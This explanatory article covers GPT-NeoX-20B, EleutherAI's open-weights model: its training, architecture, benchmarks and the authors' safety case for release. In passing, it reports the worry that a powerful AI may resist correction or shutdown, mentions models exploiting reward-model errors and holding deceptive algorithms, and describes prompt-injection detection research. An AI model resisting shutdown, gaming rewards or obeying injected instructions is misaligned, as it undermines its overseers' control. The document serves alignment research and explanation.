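# GPT-NeoX-20B and its authors' safety argument for releasing it

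## What GPT-NeoX-20B was and in what sense it was the largest

GPT-NeoX-20B is a language model with 20 billion parameters that EleutherAI, an online collective of volunteer researchers, released in February 2022. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that are set during training. Anyone who has them can run, inspect and alter the model. EleutherAI put the weights online for anyone to download, a practice now known as open weights. At the time, nobody had released a larger model of the same general type this way.

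GPT-NeoX-20B is autoregressive, meaning that it learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text from the tokens before it. It is also dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters on every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them.

EleutherAI made a safety argument for the release in its finished paper on the model, *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022). The group argued that open weights would help alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including those more capable than people, do what people intend. They hoped open weights would also help mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. They expected the release to add little to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

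### GPT-3 and the beginnings of EleutherAI

EleutherAI set out to copy GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and could attempt many tasks without further training, given a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot use) or none at all (zero-shot use). OpenAI kept the weights and offered access through an API, which let customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. According to *GPT-SW3* (2023), a paper on a Nordic language model, most other developers of large models in 2020 and 2021 published no weights either, including those of Jurassic-1, Ernie 3.0 and Gopher. Without the weights, outside researchers could at best observe a model's output.

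In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. According to an anniversary post by EleutherAI (2021), the idea had started as a half-serious exchange on someone else's server, and the group first called itself LibreAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. The group had computing power because Leahy already had access to a generous supply of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning.

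### The Pile

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI spent months assembling the Pile, an 825 GiB collection of English text from 22 sources. It published a paper on the Pile on January 1, 2021, and later trained GPT-NeoX-20B on the dataset.

Black and colleagues sort the sources of the training data into five kinds. Academic writing includes biomedical papers and abstracts, arXiv preprints, philosophy papers, court opinions, patents and grant records. The web material comes from Common Crawl, OpenWebText2, Stack Exchange and the English Wikipedia. The prose comes from three collections of books. Dialogue includes film and YouTube subtitles, chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system, Hacker News comments and proceedings of the European Parliament. A miscellaneous group contains code from GitHub, generated mathematics problems and emails from the energy company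 Enron. GPT-3's data was narrower, consisting of web pages, books and Wikipedia.

One of the three book collections, which Black and colleagues list as Bibliotik, is better known as Books3. It holds the text of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate e-book site. In the summer of 2023, a group of authors sued Meta, which had used Books3 to train its LLaMA models. That August, the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the archive that hosted Books3 to take it down.

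Authors could make such complaints partly because EleutherAI had disclosed what was in the Pile. Stella Biderman, a lead author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper and by then EleutherAI's executive director, counted this as an advantage of open data in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, because anyone can check whether their own writing is in the training set. She also conceded that openness had become a liability, and asked the senators above all for clarity on copyright. EleutherAI's own response was the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed and public-domain text that it published with partner institutions in June 2025 and lists among its current work.

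### The CoreWeave arrangement

The day after the Pile appeared, EleutherAI announced an agreement with CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, the chips on which most developers train their models. CoreWeave would supply enough GPUs to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, try to distil the model into something cheaper to run, and publish the weights. "No money is being exchanged in either direction," Biderman told the members. EleutherAI had intended to do the last two anyway, and Biderman said CoreWeave liked open-source code and wanted to break Microsoft's monopoly.

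A worldwide chip shortage in 2021 delayed the GPUs, and the group used its TPUs in the meantime. It had already trained two models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which it regarded as practice and left on its hard drives for months. It released them on 21 March 2021 and was surprised by the demand. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J-6B followed in June and performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

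CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of the year, and EleutherAI trained the model on 96 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The group had planned to release it at the end of December, but the model was still improving after one full pass through the Pile, so they began a second pass and trained until late January. The finished model was about a ninth of the size envisaged in the agreement.

### Release

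EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022. For the first week, people could use it only through GooseAI, a commercial hosting service that CoreWeave (2022) launched the same day as a joint venture with Anlatan, the company behind the writing tool NovelAI. EleutherAI (2022) explained the seven-day delay as a thank-you to its compute donors. Although no money changed hands, CoreWeave gained a commercial benefit beyond publicity because its venture was the model's only supplier for that week.

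On 9 February, EleutherAI published the weights on The Eye, a public file archive, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, including for profit. But it called the model a research artifact and recommended against using it in a commercial product without careful consideration.

EleutherAI released a draft paper with the weights, and a later retrospective by the group describes the week before as a "mad dash" of writing and benchmarking. The finished paper followed on 14 April 2022. Its case for the release differs from the draft's, so it matters which version a critic or defender means. In the finished paper, EleutherAI also offered checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at regular points during training, for people who wanted to study how the model had developed. The gap between the two dates causes some confusion about the model's age. *A Survey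 of Large Language Models* (2023), for example, dates every model by its paper and so puts this one in April.

### What "largest" meant

EleutherAI worded its claim to a record more carefully in April than in February. The February announcement called GPT-NeoX-20B, to its authors' knowledge, "the largest publicly accessible pretrained general-purpose autoregressive language model". CoreWeave's press release called it "the largest publicly available language model". In the April paper, Black and colleagues called it the largest "dense autoregressive model that has publicly available weights", which is the only one of the three descriptions that holds up well.

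The requirement of public weights excludes by far the most larger models. In the April paper, Black and colleagues rank GPT-NeoX-20B thirteenth among all dense language models, public or private. The largest had more than 500 billion parameters, over 25 times as many. One of the twelve ahead of it was GPT-3, which they call publicly accessible, since anyone willing to pay could use it through the API. If "publicly accessible" includes paid API access, the February announcement was wrong. EleutherAI evidently meant access to the weights, as it specified in April.

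The word "dense" excludes a group of models from Meta. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) described autoregressive mixture-of-experts models of 52 billion, 207 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, and made their models "publicly available for research use". The largest has 55 times as many parameters as GPT-NeoX-20B, but the comparison is misleading because every second layer of these models contains 512 separate blocks, called "experts", and each token passes through only two of them. FAIR, the Meta laboratory that built the models, estimates that the 1.1-trillion-parameter version needs only 30% more computation than a dense model of 6.7 billion parameters. It consistently outperformed that dense model, but Black and colleagues judged that no public mixture-of-experts model matched a dense model of 10 billion parameters.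 It is therefore reasonable to leave such models out of the ranking, provided that the claim is explicitly limited to dense models.

Phang and colleagues, writing for EleutherAI in October 2022, say that GPT-NeoX-20B was at its release the largest publicly available English language model "of any type". Meta's larger models were also English, so the claim is true only if a release restricted to research does not count as public.

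The word "autoregressive" makes less difference. It excludes models that learn by filling in gaps in a text, such as Google's Switch-C, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. But "dense" already excludes Switch-C, which Google's *Model Card for Switch Transformers C* describes as a mixture-of-experts model. *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Google had published the Switch Transformer's code but not its trained weights. In an appendix to the April paper, Black and colleagues drop "autoregressive" and still claim the record.

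GPT-NeoX-20B was only about 50% larger than its nearest open competitors. Several had 13 billion parameters, including the largest dense model from the same Meta project and a version of the Chinese model PanGu-α. EleutherAI has claimed similar records for GPT-Neo and GPT-J-6B, but those claims are weaker because Meta had published the 11-billion-parameter Megatron-11B before either model. Phang and colleagues set Megatron-11B aside because it performed worse than much smaller models, and Black and colleagues could not get its code to run. In a statement to the Senate forum, Biderman gave all three EleutherAI models the title of "largest open source language model in the world" without mentioning Megatron-11B. The claim for GPT-NeoX-20B does not require excluding Megatron-11B, which was smaller.

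### How long the record lasted

GPT-NeoX-20B held the record for free download for 83 days. On 3 May 2022, Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced a family of models named OPT. Anyone could download the versions with up to 30 billion parameters, though the licence forbade commercial use, and the 30-billion-parameter version took the record. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, went only to researchers who applied for it and whom Meta approved. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) reported in late July that more than 4,500 people and institutions had asked for the model and that Meta had granted access to 668 entities.

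Meta released a larger OPT model, with 66 billion parameters, on 22 June. The next day the Russian company Yandex released YaLM-100B, a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 800 A100 chips. According to The Hindu's *Russia’s Yandex opens public access to AI large language model*, Yandex claimed that no larger GPT-like model was open for commercial use. Yandex's *yalm-100b* (2022) shows that the licence was Apache 2.0, the same as EleutherAI's. If Yandex was right, GPT-NeoX-20B had remained the largest option for a company that wanted to build a product for about four and a half months, longer than the 83 days.

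A collaboration of more than a thousand researchers released BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, on 12 July. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) offered it to any person or institution that accepted the terms of its Responsible AI License. BLOOM was about the same size as GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier, and people could download it without an application.

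By EleutherAI's own count, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied with two others as the sixth-largest open model by the end of 2022. The group did not try to regain the record. Its members reasoned that other organisations were now releasing large models, so EleutherAI could turn to the research it had originally wanted such models for.

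## Architecture, training and test results

GPT-NeoX-20B is a transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-3 and most other large language models. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block lets every token draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. EleutherAI followed GPT-3's design closely, and most of its changes to that design came from its earlier model, GPT-J-6B.

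### Shape and parameter count

The model has 44 layers and represents each token as a vector of 6,144 numbers. Each attention block has 64 heads, which work in parallel on 96 numbers each. The model can process at most 2,048 tokens at once.

Almost all the parameters are in the model's 44 layers. Each layer has an attention block with four 6144 × 6144 matrices. It also has a feed-forward block that expands each vector to four times its width and shrinks it again, using two matrices of 4 × 6144² numbers each. Each layer therefore has 12 × 6144² parameters, and all 44 have about 19.93 billion.

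Most of the remaining parameters are in two embedding tables. One turns tokens into vectors at the start, and the other turns the final vectors into a score for each possible next token. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, but the tables have 50,432 rows, including padding, according to a script by EleutherAI (2024) for merging the model's files. Together the tables add 2 × 50,432 × 6144, or about 0.62 billion, parameters. With about 3.5 million small correction terms, the total is 20,554,567,680, the same figure as on EleutherAI's model card.

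### Departures from GPT-3

Attention by itself takes little account of word order, so a transformer needs a way to mark positions. GPT-3 learned a separate vector for each position and added it to the token's embedding. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed in 2021. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another by multiplying a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second, number by number, and adding up the products. The rotary method groups numbers in these vectors into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position.

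If a query pair and a key pair are both (1, 0) and the arrow turns by one radian per position, as it does for the first pair, then a query at position 5 becomes (0.284, −0.959) and a key at position 3 becomes (−0.990, 0.141). Their dot product is −0.416. At positions 105 and 103 they become (−0.241, −0.971) and (−0.782, 0.623), and the dot product is still −0.416, which is the cosine of 2, the distance between the tokens. In the April paper, Black and colleagues call the dependence on distance linear, which is loose because the score follows the cosine of an angle that grows linearly with distance.

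EleutherAI applied rotary position embeddings to only a quarter of each attention head's dimensions (24 of 96) because this gave the best balance of performance and speed in its early experiments.

Another change concerns the order of work within a layer. GPT-3 runs the attention block first and passes the result to the feed-forward block. GPT-NeoX-20B runs both on the same input and adds their outputs:

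output = x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

Here x is the layer's input vector, and LN is a layer norm, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies learned adjustments.

Running the blocks in parallel reduces communication between GPUs. EleutherAI split every layer across two GPUs, so each GPU computed only part of each block's output, and the two had to exchange their parts and add them up. This takes two exchanges per layer when the blocks run one after the other, but only one when they run in parallel, because each GPU can first add its own parts together. The same saving applies when training works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. In the software that produced GPT-J-6B, the parallel arrangement had made training 15% faster, with similar progress in the early stages.

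The formula has two layer norms because of a coding mistake. EleutherAI meant the two blocks to share one, as they do in GPT-J-6B, but noticed the error when training was too far along to restart. The group then compared the two versions in small models and found no difference. The extra norms account for about 0.003% of the parameters. Black and colleagues disclosed the mistake in the April paper but not in the February draft.

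In half of GPT-3's layers, a token can draw on only some of the earlier tokens. EleutherAI used full attention in every layer of GPT-NeoX-20B because this was simpler to program. Researchers call layers with full attention "dense", which is a different sense of the word from the one that distinguishes dense models from mixture-of-experts models.

Finally, EleutherAI chose different random starting values for the weights. Those in the last matrix of each feed-forward block had a typical size of 2/(L√d), or about 0.0006, where L is the number of layers and d is the width of the vectors. This scaling keeps the numbers inside the network from growing as it gets deeper and wider, and the factor of 2 allows for the parallel blocks. The weights in the other matrices had a typical size of √(2/(d + 4d)), or about 0.008.

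### The tokenizer

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model reads it. GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer, like GPT-2's, uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. Both vocabularies have 50,257 tokens, but EleutherAI built its own from the Pile, and about a quarter of its tokens differ from GPT-2's. The new tokenizer also treats a word at the start of a text like a word after a space, and it has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces.

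The last change matters most for code, which programmers indent with spaces. In the February draft, Black and colleagues show a short function for computing Fibonacci numbers that takes 55 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 39 with the new one. On held-out text from the Pile, the new tokenizer uses about 10% fewer tokens overall and 23% fewer on code from GitHub. With spaces excluded, the saving on code falls to 6%.

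GPT-NeoX-20B's tokenizer needs fewer tokens than GPT-2's only on the kinds of text that are especially common in the Pile. On C4, a separate collection of web text, the two need almost exactly the same number. "Hematopoietic" takes six tokens in GPT-2 and one in GPT-NeoX-20B, while "Schwarzenegger" goes from one to five. In the draft, Black and colleagues expected the scientific and technical slant to reduce the model's performance somewhat on web pages and books, but they lacked the resources to measure the effect.

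### The training run

The 96 A100 GPUs were split across twelve servers, eight to a server. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 41 gigabytes, more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on each GPU, so EleutherAI spread each copy of the model over the eight GPUs of one server. This kept the heaviest traffic on the server's fast internal connections. Within each copy, two GPUs shared each matrix (tensor parallelism of 2), and four such pairs each held a consecutive portion of the layers (pipeline parallelism of 4). The twelve copies processed different text and combined their results after every step.

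In its retrospective, EleutherAI recalls spending two weeks getting the network between the servers to perform well. The group had also set aside too little storage for the checkpoints, so someone had to move the files by hand. The run crashed more than once because nobody had moved them.

Training took 150,000 steps and 1,830 hours, or about 76 days. According to the configuration file, each of the twelve copies of the model processed 32 batches of 4 sequences per step, for a total of 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 3.15 million tokens. The paper's text gives 1,538 sequences, apparently in error.

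A more consequential slip concerns the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Both versions of the paper give 0.97 × 10⁻⁵ in the text, and the model card repeats this, but the configuration table gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, ten times as high. The table is almost certainly right, so anyone who copied the rate from the text would train the model far too slowly. Black and colleagues say they chose a rate between those used for GPT-3's 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions, which were 10 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁵. They also say the rate fell to a tenth of its starting value by the end of training, and the table lists a minimum of 0.97 × 10⁻⁵.

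EleutherAI borrowed such settings because it could not afford to test alternatives at full size. In the April paper, Black and colleagues concede that the settings were almost certainly not optimal for a model with different data, tokenizer and architecture. In the draft, they also wondered whether their batch of 3.15 million tokens, the same size as the largest GPT-3's, was too big for a 20-billion-parameter model.

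Developing and training the model used 66 megawatt-hours of electricity, and Black and colleagues estimate that this emitted 31.73 metric tons of carbon dioxide. Elsewhere they write "just under 35 metric tons", evidently because they confused metric tons with the smaller US ton.

### Tokens, compute and the Chinchilla rule

At 3.15 million tokens per step, 150,000 training steps come to about 472 billion tokens. EleutherAI gives 400 billion in its retrospective, but the higher figure is more reliable because it follows from the published configuration, and the final checkpoint is numbered step 150,000.

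A standard estimate of training compute is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For GPT-NeoX-20B this comes to 6 × 20.55 billion × 472 billion, or about 6 × 10²² operations, a little under a fifth of the same estimate for GPT-3. Black and colleagues report 117 trillion operations per second per GPU. At that speed, 96 GPUs running for 1,830 hours would perform 7.4 × 10²² operations, which is somewhat more. The excess is probably due to a memory-saving setting that made the GPUs discard intermediate results and recompute them later. This raises the work to about eight operations per parameter per token, or 7.8 × 10²² in total.

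In March 2022, after EleutherAI had trained GPT-NeoX-20B, DeepMind published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. It found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. The resulting rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's model Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2. EleutherAI had not planned its amount of training text by any such calculation. One pass through the Pile came to about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3's training, and would have given GPT-NeoX-20B about 15 tokens per parameter. An improvised second pass raised the ratio to 23, or just under 20 by the retrospective's count.

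In its retrospective, EleutherAI calls GPT-NeoX-20B the first "chinchilla-optimal" language model and says this happened "completely by happenstance". The model's ratio of training tokens to parameters does fit the Chinchilla rule, but the rule assumes that no text is repeated, and more than a third of the model's training tokens were repeats.

### Repeated data

Most developers at the time trained for a single pass over their data, and many removed duplicate documents first. EleutherAI trained for more than one pass and did not remove duplicates. The Pile also includes some sources several times on purpose, to give high-quality text more weight, so the model saw parts of it more than twice.

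Black and colleagues saw no sign that repeated data harmed the model, since its error on held-out text kept falling after the second pass through the training data began. But they had no comparison model trained on deduplicated data, so they could not tell whether removing duplicates would have produced a better one. The held-out text also came from the Pile and may have contained near-copies of training documents, which would make the test too easy. They list the duplicates among the model's limitations because many other researchers had found deduplication helpful. They also recommend deduplication for any commercial model, because a model trained on a passage many times is more likely to reproduce it word for word.

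### Test results

Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B mainly with GPT-3 and FairSeq 13B, the largest dense model from a Meta project that also produced mixture-of-experts models. They could afford only zero-shot tests of GPT-3.

| Test (% correct) | GPT-NeoX-20B, zero-shot | GPT-NeoX-20B, five-shot | FairSeq 13B, zero-shot | FairSeq 13B, five-shot | GPT-3 175B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
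| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 72.0 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuation) | 53.5 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 59.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 72.3 | 74.6 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 76.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.9 | 34.7 | 27.0 | 32.3 | 40.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 57.0 | 99.2 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 76.9 |
| Three-digit addition | 9.9 | 59.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 34.2 |

The April paper reports that GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 language tests and worse on 4, with 6 within the margin of error. The paper's result tables do not support this. Across their 32 comparisons of the two models, GPT-NeoX-20B scores higher in 16, lower in 15 and the same in one. If only differences of more than two standard errors count, it scores higher in eight and lower in two, and the other 22 differences fall within that range. It was probably the better model, but not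 by much, considering that it was about 50% larger.

Both clear losses are on HellaSwag, where a model must pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Black and colleagues first blamed the large share of the Pile that is not ordinary prose. But GPT-NeoX-20B beat FairSeq 13B on LAMBADA, a similar test, so they called the HellaSwag losses "largely inexplicable".

The model stands out in arithmetic. Given five solved examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time, compared with 5% for FairSeq 13B. Black and colleagues attribute this to the amount of mathematics in the Pile, but warn against concluding that the model had learned to calculate. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues had shown that GPT-J-6B, trained on the same data, did better on sums whose terms were common in the Pile. On five-digit addition, GPT-NeoX-20B scored only 3%. This drop is consistent with memorization,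 because a large collection of text can contain many of the roughly 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but there are billions of pairs of five-digit numbers. An unreliable general method would also fail more often on longer sums, so the scores alone can't show whether the model was recalling answers or calculating them.

Much of the evidence for the April paper's claim that GPT-NeoX-20B is an especially "powerful few-shot learner" also comes from arithmetic. Black and colleagues report that five examples raised the model's average score by 6 percentage points, compared with 2 for FairSeq 13B. GPT-NeoX-20B's average gain was 24 points on the ten arithmetic tests but only 0.2 on the 15 language tests that had scores both with and without examples.

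Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, are harder to interpret. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. In the announcement, EleutherAI reports zero-shot averages of 29.0% for GPT-NeoX-20B, 26.8% for FairSeq 13B and 33.4% for the largest GPT-3. The April paper reports that GPT-NeoX-20B did much better than GPT-3 with five examples. But the paper took its GPT-3 figures from the test's creators, and the scoring method greatly affects results. EleutherAI later found that models did far better if it measured the probability they gave to the text of the right answer instead of its letter. The improvement was about as large as that from increasing a model from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. The lead over GPT-3 may therefore be an artefact of scoring. In a later five-shot evaluation listed on the model card, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.0%, the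 same as guessing.

According to the same model card, GPT-NeoX-20B solved 2.4% of the grade-school math word problems in the GSM8K test. Leading open models have long scored above 90% on it.

Black and colleagues did not test GPT-NeoX-20B's programming ability. They had made many of their design choices with code in mind, including the tokens for spaces, but underestimated how difficult and expensive the existing coding tests were to run.

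### The merging bug

The original version of EleutherAI's February announcement said that GPT-NeoX-20B did worse than FairSeq 13B on standard language tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. A bug in EleutherAI's code for joining the model's weights had lowered its scores. Two GPUs had shared each matrix during training, so EleutherAI had saved the weights in halves, which people had to join to run the model on one GPU.

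The group later found ways around the bug, and all the scores in the paper come from the unmerged weights. EleutherAI's public training log, *GPT-NeoX 20B Pretraining*, has the same final scores for LAMBADA and HellaSwag. But people kept asking why the model had been a disappointment, and EleutherAI concluded in the retrospective that it is important to "get the narrative right the first time".

The original statement was wrong about LAMBADA but right about HellaSwag, where GPT-NeoX-20B trails FairSeq 13B even with intact weights, so the retrospective goes too far in calling the statement untrue. In the current version of the announcement, which gives the higher LAMBADA score, GPT-NeoX-20B still averages 49.3% on the seven language tests, compared with 50.4% for FairSeq 13B.

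## The claim that alignment research needs open weights

Black and colleagues do not lay out their case for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B as a single argument. Between them, the February draft and the April paper contain five claims:

1. The first transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, may work much like today's language models, so what researchers learn from these models can carry over.
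2. Some important properties appear only in large models, and much of the research on them requires the weights, which an API does not provide.
3. Most people who would do this research have no access to such models.
4. Releasing the model adds little to capabilities research.
5. Withholding models does not prevent harm.

Black and colleagues conclude that the release does more good than harm, but only in "the particular circumstances of this release". In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI had said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what the model was capable of.

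Black and colleagues write in the draft that many research questions require models "as close to the cutting edge as possible", yet they consider the release acceptable partly because GPT-NeoX-20B was well behind the cutting edge. Their argument therefore works only for models that are large enough to show what researchers want to study but too weak to help anyone build something more dangerous.

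### What changed between February and April

Black and colleagues begin the draft's discussion of broader impacts with existential risk. They write that transformative AI is approaching and will cause catastrophic damage if its values do not match human ones. In their view, a powerful system can turn a small error in its goal into a large one, and it may resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. They see a significant chance that developers will build such a system mainly with existing techniques, which would make experiments on existing models valuable. They reason that, since nobody can realistically halt capabilities research, work that advances alignment more than capabilities should reduce the risk.

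The April paper opens instead with the habit of publishing papers about large language models without releasing the models. Black and colleagues dispute the usual justification, which is that public access would cause harm. They also add a second group of beneficiaries, AI ethics researchers, by which they mean people who study the effects of current technology rather than future systems. Both groups need models they can examine independently. The paper also puts more weight on the benefit to people with less money and infrastructure than the large laboratories.

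A reader who doubts that AI threatens humanity can accept the April argument, but it gives weaker reasons why researchers need weights. The April paper omits the draft's passage on what an API cannot provide and keeps only a complaint about the terms of OpenAI's API, which costs money and gives no access to GPT-3's training data. A cheaper and more generous API would largely resolve that complaint. The draft is therefore the better source for the first two claims, and the April paper for the claim that withholding models does not prevent harm, which appears only briefly in the draft.

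In April the group added evidence that the benefits were "not hypothetical", citing seven works that earlier releases had made possible. At least two of them, a study of where GPT models store facts and a method called the logit lens, used OpenAI's much smaller GPT-2. Another concerns datasets of images and text. The list is good evidence that open models in general are useful, but it does little to show that researchers needed one with 20 billion parameters.

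### Five research directions

Both versions list the same five directions for alignment research. The first is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers would look inside a model for deceptive or otherwise harmful algorithms before these caused failures in the real world.

Another is to use language models as reward models. A reward model scores an AI system's behaviour in place of a human judge, and the system learns to get high scores, even by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Black and colleagues suggest that language models learn a useful representation of human values from predicting human writing, and so might be harder to exploit as reward models. They concede there are theoretical limits to learning human values, but hope the method could still align "weaker superhuman AIs".

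They also propose making a model's reasoning readable by prompting or training it to split problems into steps or write an internal monologue. They warn that the monologue may have nothing to do with how the model reaches its decision.

A language model can also simulate an agent by predicting what a character with a goal would do next in a story. Such an agent imitates typical behaviour instead of searching for the most effective action, so it might be less inclined to seek power or pursue a badly specified goal to extremes. It might also be less capable than an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success directly.

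Finally, language models could help alignment researchers by suggesting ideas, assisting with writing or even drafting whole papers for people to review. Black and colleagues note that the same models could also speed up capabilities research.

Interpretability requires access to a model's weights and to its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Building a reward model usually requires further training, which a company can also offer as a service. The other three directions depend mainly on how well a model responds to prompts, and GPT-NeoX-20B was a poor choice for them. A model that can solve hardly any grade-school word problems produces little reasoning worth studying and cannot draft a useful paper. A stronger model behind an API was probably better for this work, so the case for open weights depends largely on two of the five directions, interpretability and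 reward modeling.

### Controlled access as an alternative

In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued for an alternative to open release in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers, restricts how people can use it, and prevents them from modifying or reverse-engineering it.

Offering a model through a hosted service has a clear safety advantage. The developer can monitor use, cut off a user or fix a mistake, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The service could also let approved researchers read and change activations, or train a private copy, without giving them the weights. Researchers might then get to study the most advanced models, which their owners are least willing to publish. On this view, EleutherAI's argument shows that some researchers need deep access, but not that everyone should have it.

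Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues support part of EleutherAI's position in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and observe the outputs. With white-box access to weights and activations, the auditor can also mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and train it further. Casper and colleagues add that auditors need information about how the developer built and deployed the system. But they describe technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let a company grant such access with little risk of a leak. Their argument against relying on queries alone does not require anyone to publish weights.

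The remaining argument for open weights is that companies may not grant researchers the access they need. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023), EleutherAI's paper on a later set of models, gives GPT-3 only half a mark for public availability because OpenAI charges for the API and substantially restricts research on it. It adds that the models behind the API differed from those in the GPT-3 paper, and that outsiders had to estimate their sizes. Meta also granted far fewer requests for OPT-175B than it received.

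Queries can still reveal a lot about a model. Biderman and colleagues report that they got the commercial model Jurassic-1 to reproduce training text through an API, and so discovered that it had been trained on the Pile. Its developer's paper had discussed the Pile at length without disclosing that the model was trained on it.

### Three studies that used the model

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used GPT-NeoX-20B to test MEMIT, a method for changing thousands of facts in a model at once. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Michael Jordan", "plays the sport" and "basketball". Earlier experiments on GPT-2 had suggested that the feed-forward blocks of certain layers supply the object when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. MEMIT treats the second matrix in each of these blocks as a memory that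 turns a key, which represents the subject, into a value, which represents what the model associates with it. To store new facts, it changes the matrix by

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, and R is the difference between the values they require and the values the old matrix produces. C₀, which the method estimates from a sample of inputs, summarises the keys already in use and limits how much the change disturbs existing facts. MEMIT spreads the changes over several layers.

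Meng and colleagues edited GPT-NeoX-20B to insert 10,000 false facts. Afterwards the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 97.2% of direct tests and 82.2% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects they had not edited, it assigned the true answer the higher probability in 70.8% of cases, down from 81.6% before the edits. The overall score, a harmonic mean of the three rates, rose from 23.7 to 82.0.

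The foundation Open Philanthropy supported this work with an alignment grant, and Meng and colleagues hope that a better understanding of networks will help people "edit, control, and audit models". But *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edits GPT-J-6B one fact at a time, the damage to other facts keeps growing. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the layers which seem to hold a fact are not always the best ones to edit. MEMIT's success is therefore limited evidence that its inventors had found where the model stores facts.

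Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied how models pick up a task from examples in a prompt. They gave each model several examples of a simple task, such as naming opposites, and recorded the average output of every attention head at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the output of one head at a time with its recorded average. If this made the right answer more probable, the head evidently carried information about the task.

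Todd and colleagues selected 50 of GPT-NeoX-20B's 2,816 heads in this way and added up their average outputs to make a "function vector". Inserting this vector at layer 15 raised the model's accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.7% to 57.1%, averaged over six tasks. They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples, so the vector recovered more than half of that ability.

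*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. The older logit lens decodes the vector from an intermediate layer as if it came from the last one. This works fairly well on GPT-2 but often fails on other models, partly because layers represent information differently. The tuned lens first replaces the vector h with Ah + b. Belrose and colleagues learn A and b separately for each layer, so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible.

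GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest model on which they tested the tuned lens, which predicted the next token better than the logit lens did. They tested a practical application, detecting prompt injections, on a 12-billion-parameter model from the Pythia set instead. Prompt injections are inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. The tuned lens detected them almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method did at least as well on eight of the nine.

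All three studies required reading or changing a model's internals, which an ordinary API does not allow. Many of the researchers worked at universities, including MIT and Northeastern, so there was demand for this access outside the large AI companies, as EleutherAI had claimed. But researchers also needed enough computing power to use the weights. Meng and colleagues could edit GPT-J-6B on one workstation GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, while GPT-NeoX-20B required at least two GPUs. Black and colleagues had acknowledged in April that wide access to models also requires wide access to computing power.

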